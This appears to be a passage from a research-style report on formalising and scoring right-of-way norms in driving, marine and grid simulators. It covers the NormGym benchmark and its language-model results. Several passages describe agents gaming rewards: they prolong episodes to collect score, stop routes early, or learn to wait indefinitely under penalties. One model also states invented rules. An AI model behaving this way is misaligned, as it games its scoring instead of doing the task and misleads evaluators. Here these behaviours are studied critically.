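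The drawback is that somebody has to write the norms by hand, including exceptions and exceptions to those exceptions. Alcaraz thinks this seriously limits how well the approach scales, and develops a separate algorithm for extracting arguments from data. None of the norms in the Pac-Man and Taxi experiments covers which of two agents goes first. A give-way code would need further rules about the other agent's properties, like those in Busy Barracks, and the translator would have to supply facts about both agents.

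Those facts must also be correct. In Pac-Man the program can read the ghosts' positions directly from the game, but a real vehicle would have to recognise a red light or an ambulance from its sensors. Neufeld and colleagues assume this problem is solved, and warn that errors would lead to undeserved penalties and missed violations. Even simple translations can go wrong. Alcaraz's sample code labels a vehicle as speeding if its speed equals or exceeds the limit, yet a worked example in the same chapter treats driving at exactly 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone as legal. That line of code would give the judge a false fact, so it would penalise a taxi that had obeyed the law even though its reasoning was valid.

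## Right-of-way rules in driving and marine simulators

National traffic laws and the international rules for ships already settle who goes first in most encounters, so simulator designers do not have to invent give-way rules. The legal wording still has to be translated into terms a program can apply. For example, German law lets a driver without priority enter a junction only if this does not endanger traffic that has priority, so someone must define "endanger" with distances and times.

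### Turning a traffic code into tests

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) translates the central German rules for junctions into temporal logic, drawing on the traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentary and advice from lawyers. It builds these rules from predicates, which are tests that return true or false for a vehicle or a pair of vehicles, much like the verifier functions in a culture.

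Some predicates describe position and approach. The program divides the road into short stretches of lane and labels those that enter, cross and leave the junction. It can then tell whether one vehicle is approaching from the left of another, and whether either is in the conflict area, where their paths cross.

Other predicates compare priority. Each traffic sign gives a lane a number for each direction a vehicle might take:

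| Sign | Turning left | Going straight | Turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No sign, or "priority to the right" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Give way | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green arrow (right turn on red after stopping) | – | – | 0 |

The vehicle with the higher number has priority. If the numbers are equal, the vehicle on the right goes first. As with rank in Busy Barracks, only the order of the numbers matters.

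The last group defines endangerment. With the settings Maierhofer and colleagues used, a vehicle endangers another in any of these cases:

- It is in the conflict area, and the other vehicle, less than 15 metres behind it, brakes at 1 metre per second squared or more.
- It is in the conflict area, and the other vehicle will arrive there within 1 second.
- It enters the conflict area less than half a second after the other vehicle was there.

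Under the norm, a vehicle without priority may go first if the gap is large enough that the vehicle with priority is not endangered or forced to brake suddenly.

Predicates describe a single moment, and temporal logic connects them over time with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Slightly simplified, the rule of priority to the right becomes:

If another vehicle is approaching from the right with equal priority, the two vehicles' paths conflict, and no traffic light is operating, this vehicle must always stay out of the junction or avoid endangering the other.

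A vehicle can always obey a rule to yield to traffic from the right by waiting. If four cars reach an intersection together from four sides, each has another on its right, so all four can comply by waiting forever. Maierhofer and colleagues note that in some countries the law may not determine who has right of way in this situation.

The researchers ran their checks on recorded traffic from two real junctions. Almost all drivers followed the priority rule and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left, but only about 90% complied with the stop-sign rule. The formal version of that rule requires a driver to spend 3 seconds within 1 metre of the line, moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second. Many drivers rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it. Some of them might have complied if the required stop were shorter or the speed threshold higher, so a violation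 rate partly depends on the thresholds the designer chose. The formal rules also assume a clear view of the junction and leave out pedestrians and cyclists.

### Scoring how well a vehicle keeps a rule

A true-or-false check counts a near miss and a reckless dash as the same violation. A robustness score also measures the margin. The score is positive if the vehicle satisfies the rule and negative if it violates the rule, and a score farther from zero means a larger margin.

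The score starts from the predicates. For "the vehicle is more than 10 metres from the junction", a natural margin is the distance minus 10. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, give the standard definitions for combining such margins. Writing ρ (rho) for the score, they lead to the following:

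| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| if A then B | the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| eventually A | the largest ρ(A) over time |
| always A | the smallest ρ(A) over time |

The third line holds because "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. The last line holds because "always A" means A never fails, so its score is the score of A at its worst moment.

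Imagine that car E approaches a crossroads without signs while car F comes from its right. Let A be "F is approaching from the right with equal priority, and the paths conflict". Let B be "E stays out of the junction or does not endanger F". With invented scores, the encounter might go like this:

| Moment | A | B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F is still far away | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| F approaches and E slows down | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
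| E pulls out in front of F | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| F has passed | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

At the third moment, A scores 1 and B scores −0.5. The rule's score is the larger of −1 and −0.5, which is −0.5, so E has violated it. That is also the smallest score in the last column, so the rule with "always" in front scores −0.5 for the whole encounter.

Only the worst moment counts, so E would get the same total if it pulled out in front of ten cars with the same margin each time. The score also depends on how the designer scales each predicate, because there is no natural way to convert a margin in metres to one in seconds.

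The usual margins also ignore how vehicles move. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out that errors in the scores of individual predicates carry over into the score for the whole rule. For example, two cars are 10 metres from a stop line, one travelling at 5 metres per second and the other at 15. If both brake at 4 metres per second squared, the first needs about 3 metres to stop and the second about 28. A margin based on distance alone gives both cars the same score, although the second can no longer avoid a violation. The paper proposes simulating a set of possible movements for the vehicles involved and checking which comply.

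Lin and colleagues take a related approach with a program that checks a planned path against the rules. If it finds a violation ahead, it looks for the latest moment the car can still leave the plan and comply, and changes only what comes after. In the example, the faster car had to leave its plan about 18 metres earlier. They also tested the program on a real car, and it made the car stop before a stop line for the required time.

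### Robustness as a reward

*Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning* (Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues, 2023) scaled the robustness scores for three motorway rules to between −1 and 1 and gave them to the learning agent as part of both its reward and its observations. This made training more stable and helped the agent reach its goal more often.

Using the score this way can recreate the problem of the merchant who stayed with the bandits. Car E earns 0.8 in the first row of the encounter just because no other car is near, so an agent that collects the score at every step gains by prolonging the episode.

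In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) found that their agent's expected reward fell as it approached its destination, because it had fewer steps left to earn reward. To counter this, they added a reward for progress with a weight of 8, compared with a weight of 10 for robustness.

Their study uses three rules for German motorways, ranked from most to least important:

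1. Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
2. Stay in the rightmost lane when passing a no-overtaking sign.
3. Do not drive faster than vehicles in the lanes to the left, unless those vehicles are in congestion, a queue or slow-moving traffic.

The first and third rules come from *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, an earlier translation by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues. None of the three is a give-way rule, but the design could include one.

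The method is a variant of actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the future reward. Huang and colleagues replaced the actor with a conventional motion planner that generates drivable paths for the next 2 seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost, which includes the critic's estimate. A planner that looks only 2 seconds ahead usually cannot prevent a violation due in 2.1 seconds, such as being beside a long truck when a no-overtaking sign comes up. The critic's estimate is meant to help the planner act early enough to avoid such violations.

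The researchers selected 100 recorded scenes from German motorways and inserted a no-overtaking sign into each. They trained each rule's critic separately for 20,000 steps. The ranking therefore did not affect training, and the experiments do not show how the vehicle would resolve a conflict between rules.

For the safe-distance rule, the critic's predictions eventually explained about 90% of the variation in the rewards that followed. This measures how well the critic predicts rewards, not how often the vehicle follows the rule. The average reward fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there. Under the no-overtaking rule, it rose from near 0 to about 300.

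Huang and colleagues also mapped the value the critic assigned to each position on the road. With a no-overtaking sign at 300 metres, the critic's estimates began to fall at about 230 metres, while the baseline's rule score changed at 250. At the vehicle's starting speed of 15 metres per second, those 20 metres give it about 1.3 seconds more to change lanes. However, the critic received the distance to a sign from 100 metres away, while the baseline detected the sign only from 50. Some of the extra warning may therefore come from the critic's longer detection range rather than from better prediction.

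The researchers conclude that their method outperforms the baseline, but they report no violation rates for either. The maps are evidence that the critic learned to anticipate a rule, but showing that the vehicle drove more lawfully would require a count of violations. The no-overtaking rule, which involves no other vehicle, was the easiest to learn, and the rule about traffic to the left was the hardest, with the critic's estimates remaining unstable. Give-way rules may also be hard to learn, since they depend on other vehicles at least as much as the rule about traffic to the left.

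### Give-way and stand-on vessels

The international collision regulations for ships (COLREGS) assign a role to each of two vessels on a collision course. A give-way vessel must change course to avoid the other. A stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed so that the other can predict where it will be.

| Encounter | Role | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Both give way | Turn right |
| Crossing, with the other vessel on the right | Give-way | Turn right |
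| Crossing, with the other vessel on the left | Stand-on | Keep course and speed |
| Overtaking | Give-way | Turn to pass clear |
| Being overtaken | Stand-on | Keep course and speed |

The stand-on duty makes marine rules a stricter test than typical road rules. A driver who yields needlessly at a junction breaks no rule, but a stand-on vessel that does so violates its duty and may turn into the path of the vessel trying to avoid it. An agent that always yields would therefore fail in about half of crossings if it were equally likely to be the stand-on or the give-way vessel.

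Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote vessels' give-way and stand-on duties in temporal logic. Their rule for crossings applies once an encounter has lasted long enough for a crew to be sure of it. The give-way vessel must then make a suitable turn within a set time, and the turn must be large enough for the other crew to recognise. By a second deadline, the two vessels must no longer be on a collision course. The stand-on vessel must not turn until its duty ends.

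The duty to make a last-minute manoeuvre when a collision is imminent takes priority over all the other norms. The give-way rules come next, and the stand-on rule is the weakest. A stand-on vessel therefore does not have to hold its course when a vessel that should have given way is about to hit it. To detect such an emergency, the program calculates every position that the other vessel could reach in the near future and checks whether any of them overlaps with the learner's path.

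The learning agent chooses only among actions that the program has verified, a technique called action masking. For a give-way vessel, the program constructs possible turns, predicts both vessels' movements, and keeps the turns that resolve the encounter without contact. For a stand-on vessel, it allows only keeping course and speed. In an emergency, a fixed controller takes over the steering.

In tests on critical encounters, the masked agent always complied with the formal rules, never collided and usually reached its goal. Agents trained without masking still frequently broke the rules and collided, including those given information about the rules.

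The comparison is good evidence that the mask works but weak evidence of what the agent has learned, as with the filter in Pac-Man. To measure what it has learned, an experimenter could remove the mask after training and count how often the agent chooses a forbidden action.

Krasowski and Althoff could not formally verify that their emergency manoeuvres minimise the risk of collision, because the regulations do not specify how to do this. Their guarantee also depends on perfect information about the other vessel's position and movement, and on open water with no obstacles.

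More fundamentally, the method covers only two vessels. With three, the regulations can require a vessel to hold its course for one neighbour and turn away from another, and they do not specify which duty prevails. Krasowski and Althoff regard this as a gap in the law rather than in their program. The speedboat simulation could use sixteen boats because its designers wrote their own rules for resolving conflicts. A simulator meant to follow the real regulations in heavy traffic needs an invented rule to fill the gap, and its violation counts will depend on that rule.

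### Learning priority from the cost of crashing

Other researchers have trained vehicles to handle junctions without a formal rule checker. In earlier studies of junctions without traffic lights, a single learner always had the lowest priority, so it could do well by waiting for every other car. Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained all the cars at once and varied the signs, so that each car had priority only some of the time.

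The experiments used three junctions, with up to three, four and eight cars. Every 100 milliseconds, each car chose an acceleration and a steering angle. It observed an image of its surroundings that showed cars with priority over it in black and cars that had to yield to it in white. The simulator set these colours according to the signs and the rule of priority to the right.

The reward for acceleration consisted of:

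- up to 0.005 per step for driving close to the target speed;
- +1 for reaching the goal;
- −1 for crashing into a car with priority;
- −0.5 for crashing into a car without priority;
- −1 for running out of time.

The reward contains no penalty for failing to yield, so a car that cuts in front of another without crashing loses nothing. Ignoring the small reward for speed, suppose that the delay from waiting lowers the value of reaching the goal from 1 to 0.8. If the car goes first with a probability p of crashing into a car that has priority, its expected reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so going first is better whenever p is below 10%. Against a car without priority, the limit is about 13%. Priority therefore makes the agent somewhat more cautious but does not oblige it to yield.

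In the ordinary tests, at least 97% of episodes ended at the goal under every combination of junction and sign. At the largest junction, the average speed fell from 8.2 metres per second without a sign to 7.4 at a give-way sign and 5.9 at a stop sign, so the cars adapted to their priority. Because a low crash rate does not prove that cars respect right of way, Capasso and colleagues tested this separately. All the cars started together at the same speed so that they would reach the junction at nearly the same time. An episode counted as an infraction if any car crossed before one with higher priority.

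| Junction | Most cars at once | Episodes with an infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 1.5% |
| Medium | 4 | 1.0% |
| Hard | 8 | 13.7% |

More cars mean more chances for an infraction, since four cars form 6 pairs and eight form 28. If every pair carried the same risk as at the medium junction, about 4.6% of episodes at the hard junction would contain an infraction, so the number of cars probably explains only part of the increase. Capasso and colleagues suggest that cars risk crossing more often because the space is larger.

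Some of those crossings might have been legal under Maierhofer and colleagues' version of the German rules, which lets a car without priority go first if it endangers nobody. A car has more room to do that at a larger junction. Running the formal check on the same episodes would separate the dangerous crossings from the harmless ones.

The agents mostly followed the legal order, but the simulator computed that order for them and indicated it with colours. Each car could see its own sign but not the others', so it relied on the colours to learn who had priority. The result shows that agents can learn to act on a reliable signal of priority, but testing whether they can work out priority from signs and positions would require making all the signs visible and removing the colours.

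According to Capasso and colleagues, road rules emerge in Pal, Philion and colleagues' *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) as the optimal solution to a traffic-flow problem. Such rules are conventions and need not match the law. When two cars meet at a symmetrical crossroads, they can avoid a crash by letting the car on the right go first or by letting the car on the left go first. Learners that settled on the second convention could drive just as smoothly as learners that settled on the first, but they would break German law at every such encounter. Crash rates and travel times cannot distinguish the two groups, so an experimenter who wants to measure legal compliance has to record which car went first and compare that with the traffic law.

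### What CARLA and CommonRoad-RL score

CARLA is a widely used driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Its *Traffic Scenarios* include turning left across oncoming traffic, turning right into crossing traffic, yielding to bicycles, and making way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. At junctions without traffic lights, the first vehicle to enter has priority. An agent trained on the German rule could therefore wait for a car on its right when it has priority in CARLA.

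The scoring covers less than the scenarios do. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the driving score for a route as

driving score = R × 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where R is the percentage of the route completed, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is a coefficient for their severity. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

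An agent that completes its route but fails once to yield to an ambulance scores 100/1.4 = 71.4. If it instead hits an ordinary car while turning left, it scores 100/1.7 = 58.8. If it makes the same turn and forces the oncoming car to brake hard, without a collision, it can still score 100, because there is no separate infraction for failing to yield to ordinary traffic. That turn violates the German rules as Maierhofer and colleagues wrote them.

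Excess caution also lowers the score. An agent that drives much more slowly than nearby traffic receives a penalty of up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route. With the maximum penalty in every quarter, a car that never breaks a traffic rule could score 100/2.6 = 38.5. Researchers could not tell from either score whether the agent knew when it had to yield. The results file lists infractions by type, so they can at least see failures to yield to emergency vehicles separately from the total.

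CARLA's earlier scoring formula could reward agents for stopping before the end of a route. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each failure to yield to an emergency vehicle multiplied the score by 0.7. An agent that made this mistake once in every tenth of a route would reach its highest score, 10.3, after three-tenths and fall to 2.8 by the end. CARLA changed the formula to remove the advantage of stopping early. Under the new formula, the same agent would score 13.6 after three-tenths and 20 at the end.

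CommonRoad-RL is a toolbox for training driving agents on recorded and simulated traffic. In *CommonRoad-RL*, Wang, Krasowski and Althoff describe a basic reward with four parts. In their experiments, the agent gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision, 20 for leaving the road and 10 for running out of time. A denser version added terms for approaching the goal, keeping a safe distance and staying near the centre of the lane. Neither version has a term for yielding.

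The observations they list also leave out traffic signs and the priority of other vehicles. An agent can observe another car's distance and speed, but not whether that car has right of way. At a junction where signs determine priority, it could at best learn to avoid crashes. The experiments took place on motorways, where this omission matters less.

Because users can change the rewards and observations, a researcher could add the junction rules of Maierhofer and colleagues, whose road model also uses the CommonRoad format. Recorded traffic would make violations harder to check, because the other cars replay their original movements and do not react to the learner. If the learner pulls out in front of one, that car does not brake, so the test for forcing another vehicle to brake would miss the violation. The test for a gap of at least 1 second would still work, unless the recorded car reached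 the learner first and the episode ended in a collision.

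## Inferring a rule that nobody states

The rules in the driving and marine simulators come largely from published codes. A language model that gives way to an ambulance may be recalling the highway code from its training text, so this behaviour is weak evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar norm from the agents around it. Researchers test that ability with norms so arbitrary that the agent is unlikely to have met them before. *Reading the Room* (2026), for example, tests language models on 48 invented norms that they have to infer from debates within a community.

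### Silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and "important" if it does. Its main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil who smoke their arrow feathers and use only dark ones. Neither practice seems to make the arrows fly better, but the village mocks the one man who uses bright feathers. A robot that copied only the useful steps of arrow-making would break the group's norms.

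By this definition a give-way rule is important, because yielding protects the other driver from a collision. The choice of who yields can still be arbitrary, as with priority to the right or to the left. An agent can infer from the danger of a crash that one driver has to yield, but it has to learn from others which one.

The paper's simulations suggest why groups might keep silly rules. In a group of 100 agents, each interaction has a potential victim and a bystander. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is someone who punishes violations and loses 1 point otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses points. Punishers take a small deduction in every interaction to signal that they will punish. Agents can leave the group, but ignoring that deduction, they do better to stay if more than half of the members are punishers.

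An agent estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β), where α is its starting value plus the number of punishers it has met, and β is the same for non-punishers. If α starts at 30 and β at 20, the estimate is 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or 0.59. If they start at 1.2 and 0.8, the estimate is also 0.6, but meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and the agent has reason to leave.

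Silly rules give these uncertain agents extra observations while reducing their payoffs only slightly. When silly rules governed 90% of interactions and signalling took little from payoffs, about 75% of the groups of uncertain agents survived for 250 time steps. With fewer silly rules, even the surviving groups lost most of their members. When only 40% of agents were punishers, leaving was the right choice, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster. When agents were already confident in their estimates, the extra rules only reduced their payoffs.

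### Learning from sanctions

Those agents know the rules from the start. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022) trained reinforcement learners that did not know the rules at first.

Eight agents forage among 24 kinds of berry. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one kind is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry that agent eats is worth only 1 point. Depending on the condition, there is no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, or a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that eats a taboo berry appears to the others in a different colour. Agents can punish each other by firing a beam, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target has broken a taboo, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of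 15.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too late for them to connect it with the berry. With the extra, harmless taboo, they avoided the poison better than with the important taboo alone, and the group earned more in the middle stages of training, though this advantage did not last. Köster and colleagues suggest that more violations early on gave the agents more practice in punishing. The taboos were built into the environment, which marked any agent that broke one, so the agents only had to learn what a mark meant.

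Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021; journal version 2023), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents decide which behavior to punish. Each agent sees a public record of who punished whom and uses it to train a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that the group would punish a given agent. The agent receives a bonus for punishing when that probability is at least 50% and a penalty for punishing when it is lower.

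In one of the two games, agents plant berries in three colours, and berries of each colour grow faster the more of that colour there are. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier settled on a single colour more often and earned more than groups without it, although the total amount of punishment hardly changed. Some of them settled on blue, which nobody preferred. In the other game, agents that learned only from sanctions they observed themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as those with the full public record.

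Training in these games takes hundreds of millions of steps. The group also creates its norm as it plays, so an experimenter has no fixed rule to score a newcomer against. NormGym fixes one norm in advance, hides it from the newcomer, and allows 200 steps to work it out.

### The hidden norms of NormGym

A NormGym community occupies one of ten small grids, laid out as places such as a café, a bank or a library. It has six to ten agents, whose orange, green or blue shirts show their social group. The newcomer must reach two goals in order, such as a seat and then a door. At each step it moves one cell or waits. Planning programs control the other agents. During the learning period, one of them ignores the norm so the newcomer can observe violations.

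For each norm, a function w returns 1 if an agent's move is permitted and 0 if it is not. The sanction is ω = 1 − w, and everybody can see it. With the values that Li and colleagues chose, the newcomer's reward for a step is

r = 10g − 0.1 − 5c − 20ω,

where g is 1 if it has just reached a goal and c is 1 if it has caused a collision. A newcomer that reaches both goals in 30 steps earns 17 points if it complies throughout, and ends up with −3 if it breaks the norm once.

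The 50 norms belong to four families. The appendix pairs each rule in words with the formal condition that a permitted move must satisfy, as in these examples:

| Family | Number of norms | Rule in words | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | No agent may leave through the left door. | x′ ≠ left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns. | t is even, or the action is "wait" |
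| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs one step to the right of the counter, then straight away from it. | π: right 1, then away |
| Allocation | 11 | At most one agent may occupy zone R. | x′ ∈ R ⇒ no other agent is in R |
| Allocation | (as above) | Each group leaves by its own door. | x′ ∈ D ⇒ x′ = d(c) |
| Allocation | (as above) | Agents fill the seats in order, from left to right. | x′ ∈ C ⇒ x′ = σ(k + 1) |

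Here x′ is the cell the agent moves to, t is the turn number, π is the queue's path, D is the set of doors and C is the set of chairs. The arrow means "if … then". In the last two rules, the norm depends on a property of the agent or on what others have already done.

**A door for each group.** In one version of this norm, orange agents leave by the left door, green agents by the bottom door and blue agents by the right door. The function d(c) gives the correct door for group c. Suppose that an orange newcomer steps into the bottom door:

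1. The cell is a door, so the condition applies.
2. The newcomer is orange, so d(c) is the left door.
3. The bottom door is not the left door, so w is 0 and ω is 1. The newcomer receives a red X and loses 20 points.

A green agent that makes the same move complies. A step onto any cell that is not a door also complies, because the "if" part is false.

The red X alone does not identify the norm, because five of NormGym's nine door norms forbid an orange agent to use the bottom door: a ban on that door for everybody, a duty for everybody to use the left door, the same duty for the right door, and two of the three norms that assign doors to groups. If the newcomer then sees a green agent leave by the bottom door without a sanction, only the correct norm is left. Two observations are therefore enough, provided that the newcomer learns from what happens to another agent.

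Agents must fill the chairs in the order given by the list σ, which runs column by column. When k chairs are filled, an agent may take only chair k + 1. If three are filled, for example, sitting in the fifth is a violation until somebody takes the fourth. A newcomer that relies on remembering which chair its neighbour used will therefore choose the wrong one.

This norm determines which chair comes next but gives no agent right of way to it. If two agents step into the fourth chair on the same turn, the simulator randomly picks one to stay and pushes the other aside, without counting the push as a violation.

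Queues look more promising because people in a queue usually take turns in order of arrival. But in the appendix, the formal condition for each queue norm is only a path of cells, such as "right 1, then away". It doesn't specify who reaches the counter first, so an agent that cut into the middle of the line would still be on the correct path. The program may check more than the appendix shows, since Li and colleagues elsewhere mention the ordering that a queue creates and count "join the queue at the rear" as a partly correct statement of the norm.

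The limit of one agent in zone R comes closer to right of way. In the tests, one agent is already inside when another arrives, and the second has to wait at the edge until the first leaves. The agent inside has priority whatever group either agent belongs to, and no norm in the list makes an orange agent yield to a green one.

### Learning and testing

The newcomer always learns in the café. A language model receives an image of the scene and a text description at each step, and returns an action, its current belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. The belief is final after 200 steps, and the model keeps it for the tests.

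Each norm has three test episodes in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout the newcomer has not seen. In each set of three, the newcomer belongs to each social group once, so an agent that had learned only the orange door would be sure to pass only one test in three. An episode lasts up to 100 steps.

The table gives joint success, which requires both goals and no violations. In each cell, the café comes first and the unseen layouts second.

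| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 / 69.4 | 48.5 / 54.5 | 66.7 / 54.2 | 30.3 / 24.2 | 55.3 / 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 / 44.4 | 45.5 / 57.6 | 20.8 / 29.2 | 48.5 / 36.4 | 44.0 / 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 / 36.1 | 0 / 0 | 37.5 / 14.6 | 15.2 / 15.2 | 24.0 / 16.7 |
| Deep Q-network, plain | 33.3 / 8.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8.0 / 2.0 |
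| Deep Q-network, convolutional | 44.4 / 8.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.1 / 0 | 12.7 / 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 / 100 | 84.8 / 84.8 | 91.7 / 83.4 | 84.8 / 87.8 | 90.7 / 88.7 |
| Best human attempt (25 norms) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 | 88 / 100 | 67 / 67 | 88.0 / 88.0 |

All percentages, with four smaller open models left out because none exceeded 4% overall.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of café episodes when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7% when it was given the norm, so most of its failures came from failing to infer it. The gap was widest for queues, where its success rate rose from 20.8% to 91.7%.

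The order of the two leading models also depends on the queues. Across the other three families, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 56 of 102 café episodes and Claude Opus 5 passed 51. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead by six episodes in the allocation family, which contains the rules about social groups. Each model went through only one learning period per norm, and a wrong belief about a norm can make a model fail all three of that norm's test episodes, so two norms could account for this small margin.

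Fifty people each attempted two norms from a random selection of 25. For the human figure, Li and colleagues report the best performance on each norm, because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. The results in every family are consistent with somebody having succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms (88%). With an average of four attempts per norm, this is possible even if most attempts failed. If each attempt had the same independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed 88% of the time. The result shows that most of the norms are learnable, but not whether a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

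### Networks that learned to wait

Like the GridDrive experiments, the café experiments use deep Q-networks (DQN). Each network trained for a million steps on a single norm, but it did much worse than the language models, which had far less experience of that norm.

The networks could learn the tasks. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the plain network reached all its goals in the café, with a joint success rate of 6.7%. With the penalties, it reached only 10.7% of its goals, and its joint success rate rose to 8.0%. Both kinds of network waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited on every step.

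The reward helps explain why the networks stopped moving. Waiting for a whole test episode loses 10 points, while reaching both goals in 30 steps with two violations loses 23. A network that has found no compliant route and would probably break the norm more than once therefore scores higher by standing still. An extra reward for approaching the goal got the networks moving again and raised the plain network's task success to 39.0%, but its joint success rate was still only 8.7%.

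For some norms, the networks also lacked information. One procedure norm lets an agent sit only after it has visited a marked zone, but the networks' listed inputs include no record of earlier visits. Missing information cannot explain every failure, though. Another norm forbids moving on two consecutive turns, and the networks failed every test in that family even though their inputs included their last move.

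### Own violations and other people's

To see how the language models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every belief the models stated against the true norm, on a scale from 1 to 7. The stronger models' grades improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although these models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of the grades and disagreed with about 14%, but they saw GPT-5.6 Sol's grade and reasoning first, which may have swayed them.

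A model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without sanction. The model kept this belief until it received a sanction itself.

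Part of this asymmetry may come from how the experiment presents the evidence. The prompt reports the newcomer's own violations in text, and the newcomer's memory keeps up to five older ones as well as the last ten steps. If another agent breaks the norm, a red X appears in the image for one step. The memory template lists the other agents' past positions but not their sanctions, so a model can remember another agent's violation only if it mentioned it in its reasoning. Including every agent's sanctions in the text would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

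Forgetting is a poor explanation for the 173 moves, though. There were about three per step, so a model that checked its belief against the current scene would almost always have found counterexamples.

The final beliefs also included many rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules that Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% had no basis in the true norm and another 29% repeated the instructions. In one case, it correctly described how the queue bent to the left but added a compulsory exit route and forbidden areas. Such invented rules don't necessarily lower joint success, because an agent that avoids a permitted cell only takes a longer route. An agent can therefore get a good behavioural score despite badly mistaken beliefs about the norm.

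### Imitation and irrelevant habits

A newcomer might also succeed by copying the others without knowing which behaviour the norm requires. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The agents all left by the same door under procedure norms, and alternated between moving and waiting under access and allocation norms. Departing from the habit brought no sanction.

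The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and failed on the other two, both bans on a particular door. In one case, it took the others' pauses as evidence of queueing and right of way, and missed the ban.

This is reasonable evidence against pure copying on those six norms. It does not cover queues, which the test left out, or norms that had been difficult for the model. Some of the decline may also be chance, since the six norms were chosen for their perfect scores and could only stay level or get worse on a repeat. Repeating the test without the added habit would have shown how much of the decline was chance.

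### Training on some norms and testing on others

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it separately within each family, on 33 norms in all, and tested it on the other 17. For each training question, the model produced four answers, and a program gave each a reward. The training signal for an answer was its reward minus the average of the other three. If one answer was right and earned 1 while the rest earned 0, the signal was +1 for the right answer and −1/3 for each wrong one.

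| Training task | Joint success on new norms | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a compliant action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge another agent's move | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best result, 13.7%, is 7 of 51 test episodes. The model had learned its exercises much better than this suggests. After the combined training, it judged other agents' moves correctly 83.6% of the time on new norms, compared with 53.4% for the untrained model. But its beliefs during play still hardly changed when it watched other agents.

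The table's comparison between training tasks is imperfect because the versions did not all start from the same model. The three that improved started from a model that had first been trained on successful transcripts, while the version that only judged moves started from the untrained model. Some of the improvement might come from the transcript training, which was not tested alone. The new norms were also similar to the old ones, such as a ban on the right door after training on bans on the other two.

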